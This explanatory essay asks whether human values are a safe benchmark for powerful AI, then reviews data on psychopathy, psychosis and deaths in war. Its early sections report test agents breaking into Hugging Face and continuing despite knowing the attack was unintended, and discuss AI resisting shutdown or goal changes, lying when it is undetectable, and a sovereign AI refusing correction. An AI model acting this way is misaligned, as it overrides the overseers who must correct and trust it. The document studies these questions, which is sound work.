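# Whether Human Values Are a Safe Benchmark for Powerful AI

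## What it would mean to use human values as a benchmark

Human values often serve as a benchmark in proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe. A developer can try to build an AI whose motives resemble ours, or an observer can judge an AI acceptable if it behaves as well as a person would in its place. Both uses rest on the assumption that people are reasonably safe to match. Yet a small share of people have marked antisocial traits, some experience psychosis (a loss of touch with reality), most of them without harming anyone, and people with no disorder at all fight wars. Whether the assumption holds despite these facts depends a good deal on what "human values" means and how much power the AI has.

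### Alignment, power and goals

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites, as an example of failed alignment, the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR classed this as a misalignment incident because the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and carried on. One agent's output read, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

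Großmann borrows the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of different things an AI can be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Someone who tells an assistant to order another bottle of whisky has given an instruction and expressed a preference, but buying the bottle may be against their interests.

The stakes are highest with a powerful agent, meaning a system that pursues goals and that other people, firms or states could not readily stop. A chess program pursues a goal but isn't powerful in this sense, because anybody can unplug it. A system that ran copies of itself in several countries, earned its own money and out-planned the people trying to shut it down would qualify. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect AI to pass quickly from human-level generality to superintelligence, which they define as substantially surpassing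 humans in all capacities, including military ones. They cite the board game Go as a precedent, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reason to doubt that a very intelligent system would also be wise enough to behave well. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a machine could use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build, but Bostrom adds that a machine with such a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human-like values.

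His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Even if the sand-counter doesn't value its own survival, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't count sand while it is off. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. A machine with a good goal, such as curing disease, has the same reasons.

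Together, the two theses make human-like motives look attractive. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An AI from inside the cluster would at least be familiar, and the fear is of one from outside it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, describes the form this fear takes in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On his account, they argue that current training methods leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high marks in training, that the world such an AI would most want is one people would find basically valueless, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company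 Anthropic but speaks for himself, doubts the first claim and denies that doom follows from it.

His reason relies on Yudkowsky's distinction between two kinds of AI. A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown and does not seize power, even if its values are imperfect. If we told it to stop halfway through designing a drug, it would stop. A sovereign AI steers the future by its own values and accepts no correction. It would finish the drug over our objections, and the hope is that we would later be glad it did. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that a sovereign AI's values would have to be exactly right, because slightly wrong values pursued to an extreme may destroy nearly everything of worth. But a corrigible AI's motives can be fairly alien, so long as it reliably turns down the chance to go rogue.

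Being human-like may even make an AI less corrigible. The closest human equivalents of being shut down and having one's values rewritten are death and brainwashing, which Carlsmith says people generally resist. He adds that people aren't trying to kill everyone, at least at present, so an agent can resist correction and still be tolerable to live with. Still, a faithful copy of a person seems a poor starting point for an AI that must accept being shut down.

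### Three meanings and two uses

"Human values" can mean the motives people act on, which include love of their children and pity for strangers, but also envy, loyalty to their own side and the wish to outdo others. It can also mean the values people profess and largely share, such as not killing, not stealing and keeping promises. Or it can mean what people would endorse if they knew more and had thought longer. Here, "AI with human-like values" means AI with motives resembling the first kind.

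None of the three is easy to determine. Behaviour is incomplete evidence of the motives behind it. Professed values differ between groups, conflict with one another and change over time. Großmann adds that AI systems may themselves change the values they are measured against, for example if people who talk to machines all day grow more willing to let machines decide. As for reflection, Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social motives and whether AI could have something similar, admits in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that he does not know how to install "what an idealized version of us would want" as the goal of the kind of AI he has in mind. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose avoiding the problem by aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but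 objects that somebody must then define a fair process.

Which meaning we choose changes the answers, for example when an AI could lie without being caught. Suppose an AI keeps a company's accounts and has made an expensive mistake that nobody else could ever find. The managers ask it whether the figures are right.

If an AI has human motives, its behavior depends heavily on which ones are at work. Byrnes thinks he is more scrupulous than average about honesty, and he reports that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because getting caught is always at least faintly plausible. He worries that a very powerful AI could find lies with no plausible chance of discovery, and that nothing would then hold it back. But he also notes that people take pride in being honest, and that some care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even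 though neither would expose them. An AI that copied people's fear of getting caught would therefore lie when it was sure it could get away with it, unless it had also copied their pride in honesty.

Professed values give a plainer answer, which is not to lie. Carlsmith describes an agent that follows this rule strictly, and such an agent would report the mistake. It refuses any action that involves lying, even when telling the truth now will predictably lead it to tell five lies later.

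Reflection probably gives the same result here, since the lie seems to benefit only the liar. But if a dying man asks whether his daughter survived the crash, and she did not, some thoughtful people would keep the flat rule against lying and others would lie to him. A benchmark made of reflective values gives no single answer in that case, or at least nobody has yet shown that it does.

An AI can do well by the yardstick without hitting the target. Image-recognition systems, for example, sort pictures differently from us, but Carlsmith points out that they can still be reliable enough for real work. Conversely, a perfect copy of an ordinary, decent person would hit the target exactly but might govern a country very badly.

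Using human values as a benchmark also requires defining "human values". An AI that occasionally hides an accounting error might pass if the term means how people act when they are sure they won't be caught, but it would fail the first time it hid one if the term means what people say about honesty.

### Two opening positions

One position is that human-like values are not the same as safe ones. People are ambitious, and they favour their own family, party and nation, sometimes to the point of killing for them. Their values also conflict, since people on both sides of most wars are acting from human values. A powerful AI that copied all of these values would have the human desire for dominance along with the kindness, but without the neighbours, rivals and police who restrain that desire in people. Even Byrnes, who takes human social instincts as his starting point, warns against copying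 them slavishly, and lists bloodlust and status-seeking among the things to leave out. On this view, the sensible aim is an AI that does not kill or overpower people, and describing that aim as "human values" is a mistake because the term also covers the values that should be left out.

Byrnes himself presents the opposing argument. If people can do things that eventually lead to a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. This argument has some force because humans are the only general intelligence we know of that came to care about others at all, however unevenly. But Byrnes thinks a human-like AI would also need good social motives, and he hopes to build on two in particular, pleasure at a friend's pleasure and pleasure at being well regarded.

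The second half of the dilemma is close to true by definition, because people would carry out any plan for AI, including a plan to build something better than us. The first half is more open to doubt. People have brought about good outcomes while living among others of roughly equal power who could object, refuse or throw them out. Even if people can build a good future under those conditions, we can infer little from that about one agent without equals. Byrnes recognizes part of this difficulty. He notes that our instincts operate in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and that an AI would have a different upbringing. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and neither recommends copying people wholesale. They disagree about whether the decent motives can be separated from the others, and whether they would last in an agent that nobody could stop.

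### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 a version of this question became a public quarrel among the leading AI companies over "handover", the idea that humanity should entrust the direction of its future to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reported that many people in San Francisco's AI circles count this among the better outcomes. As Teslo reads him, the blogger Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be satisfied that such a sovereign AI was fully aligned. A week later, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) attacked what Ball calls the industry's consensus that AI will sideline humans. Dean Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but the essay gives his own views, not the company's. In October, as The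 Harvard Crimson (2026) reported, he had told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and quoted Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defending human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing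 a task from beginning to end. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) includes Amodei's charge that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

Commentators disagree about what Amodei privately thinks of handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial that he supports it consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he does support it.

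Mills reports that supporters of handing over decisions to AI cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. This argument uses human conduct as a yardstick, which works tolerably well for driving because we can count the crashes of both kinds of driver. Nobody has a comparable count for running a society, and people would disagree about what to count as a failure. Amodei uses human values as a target in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he suggests one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He writes that the distribution could be "derived from human values". That phrase could refer to the values people act from or the ones they profess, and an economy that rewarded the first would look very different from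 one that rewarded the second.

If Mowshowitz is right, the companies' professed preference for human control does not settle much. He argues that none of them has worked out an alternative to handing control to AI, and that the only alternative he knows of that is no worse is not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI would keep people in charge by using AI to monitor and contain other AI, but he too expects the present course to end in a quick loss of control. A powerful AI would then act on its own values without anyone having decided that they were good enough.

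## How common antisocial traits and psychosis are, and how much violence goes with them

Psychopathy involves callousness, manipulation, lack of remorse and impulsive antisocial behavior, which are among the human traits an AI developer would least want to copy. Estimates of its prevalence among adults range from about one in 180 to about one in 22. Much of this variation comes from differences in whom researchers test and how.

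### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The modern idea of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley, who separated it from crime in the 1940s. He described people who seemed normal and were often charming but had shallow emotions and no remorse, and he thought some of them would never break the law. Robert Hare later built much of this description into the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which became the standard tool for assessing psychopathy in prisons.

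According to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), a rater completes the checklist by interviewing the person, reading their case files and scoring 20 items from 0 to 2, for a total of 0 to 40. A score of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy, though some researchers use 25 to identify a milder, "subclinical" level. A shorter screening version has 12 items and doesn't require the files. Its usual cut-offs in prisons are 18 for psychopathy and 13 for the subclinical level.

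Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and three of its items are juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and variety of crimes. Someone who exploits people coldly but has never been in trouble with the law can therefore score zero on these items, which are worth six of the 40 points. Self-report questionnaires reach such people more easily, because anyone can fill one in. But they depend on honest answers from people who may be habitually deceitful, and some also count traits that are useful in themselves. One widely used questionnaire, for example, gives points for social influence, fearlessness and immunity to stress.

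Neither method has found a natural boundary between people with psychopathy and everyone else. Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, gave a questionnaire to 289 adults chosen to match the make-up of the US population. The scores followed a bell curve, as height does, so the share of people counted as having psychopathy depends on the chosen cutoff, just as the share counted as tall does. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, define very high psychopathy as a questionnaire score in the top 5% for a person's gender, which sets the prevalence at 5% regardless of how common psychopathic traits are.

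### How common it is

The 2021 meta-analysis pooled 16 samples from 15 studies, covering 11,497 adults, and excluded prisoners and patients. Its overall estimate is 4.5%, but estimates from individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

| Group or method | Estimated rate of psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Psychopathy Checklist, any version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
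| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The 4.5% is a poor guide to the general public because seven of the samples were drawn from students and three from workplaces, and both groups had much higher rates than the community samples. The workplace rate is weak support for the popular idea that ruthless people rise to the top, because it comes from 668 people in three studies. It has attracted attention because the people tested included managers and executives.

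Most of the gap between 1.2% and 5.4% is probably due to the checklist being a stricter test, but part of it may arise because the studies using the checklist tested different people. When Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues analysed the type of test and the type of sample together, the sample still made a statistically significant difference, while the effect of the test narrowly missed significance.

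Household surveys avoid some of this trouble. Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population*, used the screening checklist with 638 people aged 16 to 74 in England, Wales and Scotland. They estimated that 0.6% had psychopathy, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 1.6%. They used a cut-off of 13. The other usual cut-off, 18, could not have given a higher rate.

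A Spanish study also found psychopathy to be rare. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy from rival theories to personality questionnaires completed by 682 people. Most of these definitions required a person to be at least one standard deviation from the average, in the psychopathic direction, on three-quarters of the relevant traits. Across the definitions, about 0.55% of people qualified, and about 1.65% met a looser standard. The researchers concluded that alarm about large numbers of people with psychopathy in society is unjustified. However, psychology students recruited the participants from their own relatives and friends, which may have left out people whose relatives and friends avoid them.

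A rate of 0.55% among 682 people is about four people. The British estimate rests on similarly small numbers, though the interviewers may have met a few more cases than the rate implies, because the survey weighted its answers to represent the population. About 1% is a reasonable working figure for strictly defined psychopathy in ordinary households, but the data are also consistent with a rate several times lower or higher.

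Antisocial personality disorder is a separate diagnosis based mainly on persistent rule-breaking and disregard for others. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, treats it as another name for psychopathy. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson reject this in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (2026), because many people with the diagnosis are not especially callous or manipulative, and a small minority of people with psychopathic traits do not qualify for it.

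Estimates for the disorder vary as widely as those for psychopathy. Its prevalence among American adults was 0.6% in the National Comorbidity Survey Replication and 4.3% in NESARC-III, a later interview survey of about 36,000 people. Chinchilla and colleagues use what they call a conservative estimate that a third of people with the disorder are high in psychopathic traits. A third of 4.3% is about 1.4%, close to the checklist's 1.2% for psychopathy. A third of 0.6% is only 0.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the checklist figure unless the overlap is much larger.

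### Whether the rates depend on social conditions

Psychologists often group psychopathy with narcissism and Machiavellianism as the "dark triad". *On the (number of) aversive traits* describes a core that all such traits share, a stable tendency towards conduct like manipulation, theft and coercion. In 2025 Ingo Zettler and colleagues compared scores on this core among nearly 1.8 million people in 183 countries. Average scores were higher where corruption, inequality, poverty and violence had been worse about two decades earlier, and the same pattern appeared among US states.

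This is a correlation, and people who answered an online questionnaire may not represent their countries. The correlation is compatible with the idea that people learn to exploit others by living in harsh societies. Exploitative people could also make societies harsh, but that is somewhat less likely because the conditions were measured first.

The evidence on psychopathy is less consistent. Prisoners in North America score higher on Hare's checklist than prisoners in Europe. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues discuss two possible explanations, that the checklist fits North American offenders better or that a European upbringing suppresses some of the traits. In the general population they found no significant difference between countries, and one large online survey found higher scores among Europeans than Americans. If social conditions do affect these traits, the motives of an AI modelled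 on humans would depend on which people it was modelled on and the circumstances they lived in.

### How much violence goes with antisocial traits

People with psychopathy commit far more than their share of violence. Chinchilla and colleagues cite Jeremy Coid and Min Yang's finding that this group made up 0.7% of the British population and accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years.

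If 1,000 adults committed 1,000 violent acts, these shares would mean that the 7 people with psychopathy committed 175 of them, or 25 each. The other 993 people would have committed 825, or about 0.83 each. The average person with psychopathy therefore commits about 30 times as many violent acts as the average person without it.

People other than those seven with psychopathy committed 82.5% of the incidents, so most of the violence in Britain would remain even if nobody had psychopathy. Someone who copied human motives into an AI but left out every psychopathic trait would exclude the most dangerous individuals and still copy the motives behind most violence.

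The figure of 30 is much less certain than it looks. It comes from a survey of 638 people, only a handful of whom scored high enough to count, and it relies on people's reports of their own violence. It also depends on the cut-off. Including people with slightly lower scores triples the group to 2.1% of adults but raises its share of incidents only to 18.7%, so the same calculation gives a rate about 11 times that of everyone else. Both results support the claim that a small group is responsible for a disproportionate amount of violence, but not a precise multiple.

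The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the checklist gives points for past antisocial conduct and researchers then find that high scorers have behaved antisocially. Studies that score people first and then track their behavior are better evidence. In one study, which Chinchilla and colleagues report, Jennifer Skeem and Edward Mulvey followed psychiatric patients for a year. Half of those with psychopathy committed a violent act, compared with 22% of the others. The risk was a little over twice as high, far below 30 times, but the comparison group was other psychiatric patients, who were fairly often violent themselves.

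The data on antisocial personality disorder cover many more people. *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour* (Chow, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined studies from several countries and found that the odds of violence were 7.6 times as high in people with the disorder as in the general population. The odds are the number of people who have been violent divided by the number who haven't. If 2% of the general population is violent, as in those studies, then about one in seven people with the disorder is violent.

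Chow and colleagues estimate that 13% of violent incidents would disappear if people with antisocial personality disorder were no more violent than others. This assumes that the disorder causes the difference, which is doubtful because repeated physical fights are among the criteria for the diagnosis, so some people have the diagnosis partly because they were violent. Drugs and alcohol also account for some of the difference. Studies that adjusted for substance use disorders found an average odds ratio of 3.9, compared with 10.8 in studies that did not.

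Personality disorders in general are a poor marker of danger. About 8% of people worldwide have one, and in the studies that Chow and colleagues reviewed, 9.4% of people with a personality disorder had been violent, compared with 2.0% of the general population. The risk varied widely between diagnoses. It was higher in people with borderline personality disorder (odds ratio 2.6), but the one study that examined avoidant and dependent personality disorders found no clear link with violence.

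Court records also show violence concentrated in a small group, without relying on any personality test. *The 1 % of the population* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) followed almost 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. By the end of 2004, 3.9% had been convicted of a violent crime. The 1.0% of the population with three or more violent crime convictions accounted for 63.2% of all such convictions. The 0.1% with eleven or more accounted for about a fifth.

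This 1% is a different group from the 1% or so who have psychopathy. Falk and colleagues chose the people with the most convictions, and any group chosen that way will have a large share of all convictions. A questionnaire given to the whole of Sweden could not have identified the same people in advance. Convictions also miss violence that the police never hear about, and the researchers left out sexual offences.

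About 35% of these repeat offenders had an inpatient diagnosis of a substance use disorder, 10% of a personality disorder and 4% of a major mental disorder such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. In the comparison group with no violent convictions, the rates were 1.6%, 0.4% and 0.5%. The true rates were probably higher in both groups, because many people with a disorder are never admitted to hospital. Men made up 89% of everyone with a violent conviction.

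Psychopathic traits also harm other people in nonviolent ways. Chinchilla and colleagues cite evidence of manipulation, abusive management and lower job satisfaction among coworkers, and note that many people with these traits seldom encounter the courts. An AI that never attacked anyone could still do this kind of harm. Crime statistics would be a poor way to look for it, since they largely miss it in people too.

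### Psychosis and violence

People with psychosis typically have delusions, which are firmly held false beliefs, or hallucinations, such as hearing voices that aren't there. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic disorder, affects roughly one person in 300. Isolated psychotic experiences are much more common, and most people who have heard a voice once do not have a psychotic disorder. John McGrath and colleagues analysed interviews with about 31,000 adults in 18 countries for a 2015 paper, and 5.8% reported ever having had a hallucination or delusion.

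*Schizophrenia and Violence* (Fazel, Gulati and colleagues, 2009) found that people with psychosis had a higher risk of violence, and that substance abuse seemed to explain part of the increase. Expert opinion has changed since the 1980s, when experts thought there was no increased risk. Campaigners have long described the link as a myth.

A more recent review, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2022, compared people with and without schizophrenia or related psychoses. According to Medicom's *Schizophrenia tied to increased risk of violence perpetration*, the odds of violence were 4.5 times as high for men with these disorders and 10.2 times as high for women. The review counted threats and arson as well as physical and sexual assault.

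Women without psychosis are so rarely violent that even a tenfold increase leaves a low rate. In studies that used official registers, fewer than one in 20 women with these disorders, and fewer than one in four men, had a record of violence over 35 years. Judging by these records, most people with psychosis are never violent. Some violence goes unrecorded, but a great deal would have to be missing to reverse that conclusion.

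The review found that misusing drugs or alcohol doubled the risk of violence among people with schizophrenia, according to Oxford Sparks' *Review highlights risk factors associated with violence in schizophrenia*. Daniel Whiting, who led the review, said that people often overstate how much mental disorders contribute to violent crime, but that ignoring the link can leave patients without the care they need. The Swedish court records support his first point. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder together were several times as common among repeat offenders as among people with no violent convictions, yet about 96% of the repeat offenders had no inpatient diagnosis of either.

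Coid notes in *Violence and Mental Disorder* that most people referred to British forensic psychiatrists for an assessment of violence have a psychotic illness. He attributes this to how the referral system works and says it does not reflect violence in the population. A psychiatrist who met violent people only through these referrals could easily get the mistaken impression that psychosis causes most violence.

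People with psychiatric disorders are also at greater risk of being attacked. *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence* (Sariaslan, Arseneault and colleagues, 2020) compared Swedish patients with their siblings who had no psychiatric disorder. This controls for much of what siblings share, including their parents and usually their childhood home. The patients had three to four times their siblings' risk of suffering violence, and a similarly raised risk of committing it.

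Schizophrenia did not follow this general pattern. After the researchers allowed for substance use and personality disorders, people with schizophrenia were no more likely than others to become victims of violence, but schizophrenia was still the strongest risk factor for committing it. Many people with schizophrenia also have a substance use or personality disorder, and those conditions seem to account for their extra risk of becoming victims.

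### Harm from values and harm from beliefs

Psychopathy and psychosis can both lead to violence, but by different routes. Suppose a woman thinks that a stranger in the street may be about to attack her, and she can strike first. A crude model of her decision is that she strikes if

p × L > w × H

where p is the probability she gives to an attack, L is the harm an attack would do her, H is the harm her blow would do the stranger, and w is how much a stranger's harm matters to her compared with her own. Say that L is twice H. If she cares about the stranger as much as herself, w is 1 and she strikes only if she thinks an attack is more likely than not. If she hardly cares about strangers and w is 0.1, a 6% chance of an attack is enough. That is harm from values.

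Now suppose that w is 1 again, but a delusion has convinced her that the stranger is an assassin, and she puts p at 95%. She strikes, although the real chance of an attack was perhaps one in a million. The harm comes from her beliefs. She cares about other people as much as anyone does, and many decent people would do the same if they believed what she believes.

Nero's team measured something close to w. They asked each participant to name seven real people, from the person closest to them (number 1) to a near-stranger (number 100). For each person, the participant made nine choices between keeping a sum for themselves and splitting $150 equally. The largest sum they could keep was $155, and a participant who split the money instead gave up $80 so that the other person could have $75.

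The amount people will give up, v, usually follows the curve v = V / (1 + kN), where V is a fixed starting value, N is the other person's number on the list and k is how quickly generosity fades with distance. For example, using invented values, someone with V = $80 and k = 0.05 would give up about $76 for their closest person and $13 for number 100. If k were 0.5 instead, the amounts would be about $53 and less than $2.

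Nero and colleagues found that generosity faded faster in 288 people with very high psychopathy scores than in 427 comparison participants. The high scorers also reported much more antisocial behaviour, and their lower regard for others statistically accounted for part of the difference. The result fits the idea that some harm comes from giving too little weight to other people's welfare, but it cannot show cause and effect because the researchers measured everything at about the same time. They also found their high scorers through a website where visitors test themselves for psychopathy, and people who seek out such a site may differ from others with the same traits.

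The evidence on beliefs comes from psychosis. Seena Fazel, the senior author of the 2022 review, told Medicom that there is now good evidence that symptoms such as "abnormal beliefs about being persecuted or about to be attacked" can cause violence. It is less clear how often they do, and many people with such beliefs hurt nobody. Witt and colleagues (2013) noted in *Risk Factors for Violence in Psychosis*, a review of 110 studies, that earlier research had reached conflicting results on the role of delusions in which people feel threatened or believe that an outside force controls them.

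Some harm comes from neither bad values nor false beliefs. In Berluti and colleagues' American sample, criminal behaviour was associated with disinhibition and boldness, but not with meanness, the scale closest to callousness. Disinhibition means poor impulse control and little forethought. A man who hits someone in a pub and is horrified a minute later may have had decent values and true beliefs but failed to act on them. Alcohol and drugs probably cause some of their harm by weakening impulse control.

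Callousness and false beliefs also mix in real people. A callous man may find it convenient to believe that his victims deserved it, and a frightened man may lose his sympathy for others after years of believing that everyone is hostile. People also act on false beliefs without being psychotic, as when governments have gone to war over weapons that did not exist.

The distinction still matters for proposals to make AI safe by giving it good values, because values determine only one side of the inequality. An AI with a perfect w can do terrible things if its p is wrong, and caring more about people may even make it act more drastically. An AI that runs a city's water supply and cares a great deal about the residents might wrongly conclude that somebody has poisoned the reservoir. It would then shut off the water to hospitals and homes to protect the residents. If the AI were corrigible, an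 engineer who had tested the water could order it to turn the supply back on. A sovereign AI with the same good values would have strong reason to refuse, because it would believe that the engineer was about to poison the city.

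## How much people kill in wars, and why ordinary people take part

Court records and surveys mostly cover people who attack others on their own initiative. They leave out organised violence, meaning killing by states or organised groups in conflicts with one another or in attacks on civilians. If most people who kill this way have no mental disorder, leaving psychopathic and psychotic traits out of an AI would not remove the motives that drive wars.

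The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research project in Sweden, keeps one of the most widely used counts of armed conflicts and the deaths they cause. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since its data begin in 1946. Eight of the 65 were between governments, up from two in 2023. Thirteen were wars, which UCDP defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in all in 2025, and only one year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 has been deadlier.

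That is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion. The homicide rate was 5.1 per 100,000 in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*. Even in an exceptionally violent year, wars and massacres killed fewer people than homicide usually does.

Deaths in organised violence, however, change faster than the homicide rate, which fell gradually from 5.9 in 2015. They quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, then halved in 2023. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) reports almost 75,600 deaths for 2019, the lowest total since the Syrian civil war broke out. *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) reports 310,000 for 2022 and 154,000 for 2023. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg report almost 160,000 for 2024.

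| Year | Deaths in organised violence | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 75,600 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 310,000 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | 154,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 160,000 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 244,600 | 3.0 |

### What the count includes

UCDP sorts organised violence into three types. A state-based conflict is a fight over government or territory in which at least one side is a government and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. In a non-state conflict neither side is a government, as when drug cartels fight each other. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of at least 25 civilians in a year by a government or a named armed group. Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict Trends* that state-based conflicts killed about 153,000 people in 2025, one-sided violence about 76,500 and non-state conflicts about 14,500. Russia's war against Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people that year.

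These totals are probably too low. UCDP's coders need some verification for every death and disregard figures they don't trust. The UCDP codebook also excludes prisoners whom a government kills in its own jails and indirect deaths, such as that of a child who starves because an army has cut off her town.

Different definitions can even reverse a trend. The UN Statistics Division reports that documented civilian deaths in conflict fell by 23% in 2025, to 37,163. Over the same year, UCDP's figure for one-sided violence rose from 14,200 to 76,500. Rustad attributes the rise to Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after taking the city of El Fasher. The UN figure includes civilians who die in bombardments, many of whom UCDP counts as battle deaths. It also covers only documented deaths, and investigators have probably documented few of those in El Fasher to the UN's standard.

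ACLED's *Raleigh Report December 2025* (2025) gives a separate count of around 244,700 deaths for the twelve months to mid-November 2025. This is very close to UCDP's total, though partly by luck, because the two projects use different rules and cover slightly different dates. About 3 per 100,000 is a fair estimate of the rate of direct deaths in 2025, but it doesn't include everyone who died because of war.

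### How old war is

Organised violence now causes about 0.4% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. The share may once have been far higher among hunter-gatherers. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) averaged 15 estimates from ancient skeletons and eight from more recent societies, and found that conflict between groups caused about 14% of deaths.

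The individual estimates vary widely. They were 0% for burials at Gobero in Niger and 46% for a cemetery in Nubia. Among recent societies, they were 4% for the Anbara of northern Australia and 30% for the Ache of Paraguay. Bowles counts as war any attack by a coalition from one group on members of another, including ambushes and revenge killings. He admits that "war" is not an ideal word for this, and compares most of it to border clashes between chimpanzees.

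Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) arrived at a much lower figure in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*. They collected causes of death for mammals and calculated how often each species kills its own kind. The study covered 1,024 mammal species and about 600 human populations, according to Popular Science's *How Humans Evolved To Hurt Each Other*. Closely related species tend to be alike, so they used our position on the mammal family tree to make a prediction for humans. They predicted that people would cause 2% of human deaths, and found a similar share in prehistoric bands and tribes.

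The gap between 2% and 14% is wider than it looks, because the 2% figure from Gómez and colleagues also includes homicide, infanticide and human sacrifice, and so should have been the higher of the two. The two teams drew on different sites and societies, and prehistoric evidence is so patchy that the choice of samples can easily change an average several times over.

*Origins of violence* (2026), a study of aggression in primates, casts some doubt on the prediction from the family tree. It reports that ancestry explained only a small amount of the variation between species in any of five types of aggression. This suggests that a species' relatives are a weak guide to how violent it will be, though it doesn't refute Gómez and colleagues, who looked at all mammals and measured shares of deaths. Gómez and colleagues also found that human violence depended on social organisation. UGRDivulga,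 the University of Granada's science news service, reports that lethal violence rose greatly in chiefdoms and fell to very low levels in more complex societies.

Others doubt that early humans had much war. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) counted every killing reported in early, high-quality descriptions of 21 nomadic foraging societies and found 148 lethal events. Where the descriptions identified killers and victims clearly, 55% of events involved one killer and one victim, often two men in conflict over a woman. In 85% the killer and victim came from the same society. Ten of the 21 societies had no event with more than one killer. Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of the killings were homicides, a few were feuds and a minority were acts of war.

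Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, objects that when a description discussed war but gave no specific deaths, Fry and Söderberg recorded no war deaths for that society, just as if it had been peaceful. Their data list only one lethal event for the Yukaghir of Siberia, which Glowacki says was a case of cannibalism during starvation. Yet the book they searched describes the Yukaghir as always on the lookout for their neighbours "in order to kill them", and as keeping watch against raids. Glowacki finds the same problem with the Kaska, the Micmac and the Andaman Islanders. Raymond Hames reanalysed the data without the unclear cases and attributed about half of the deaths to violence between groups.

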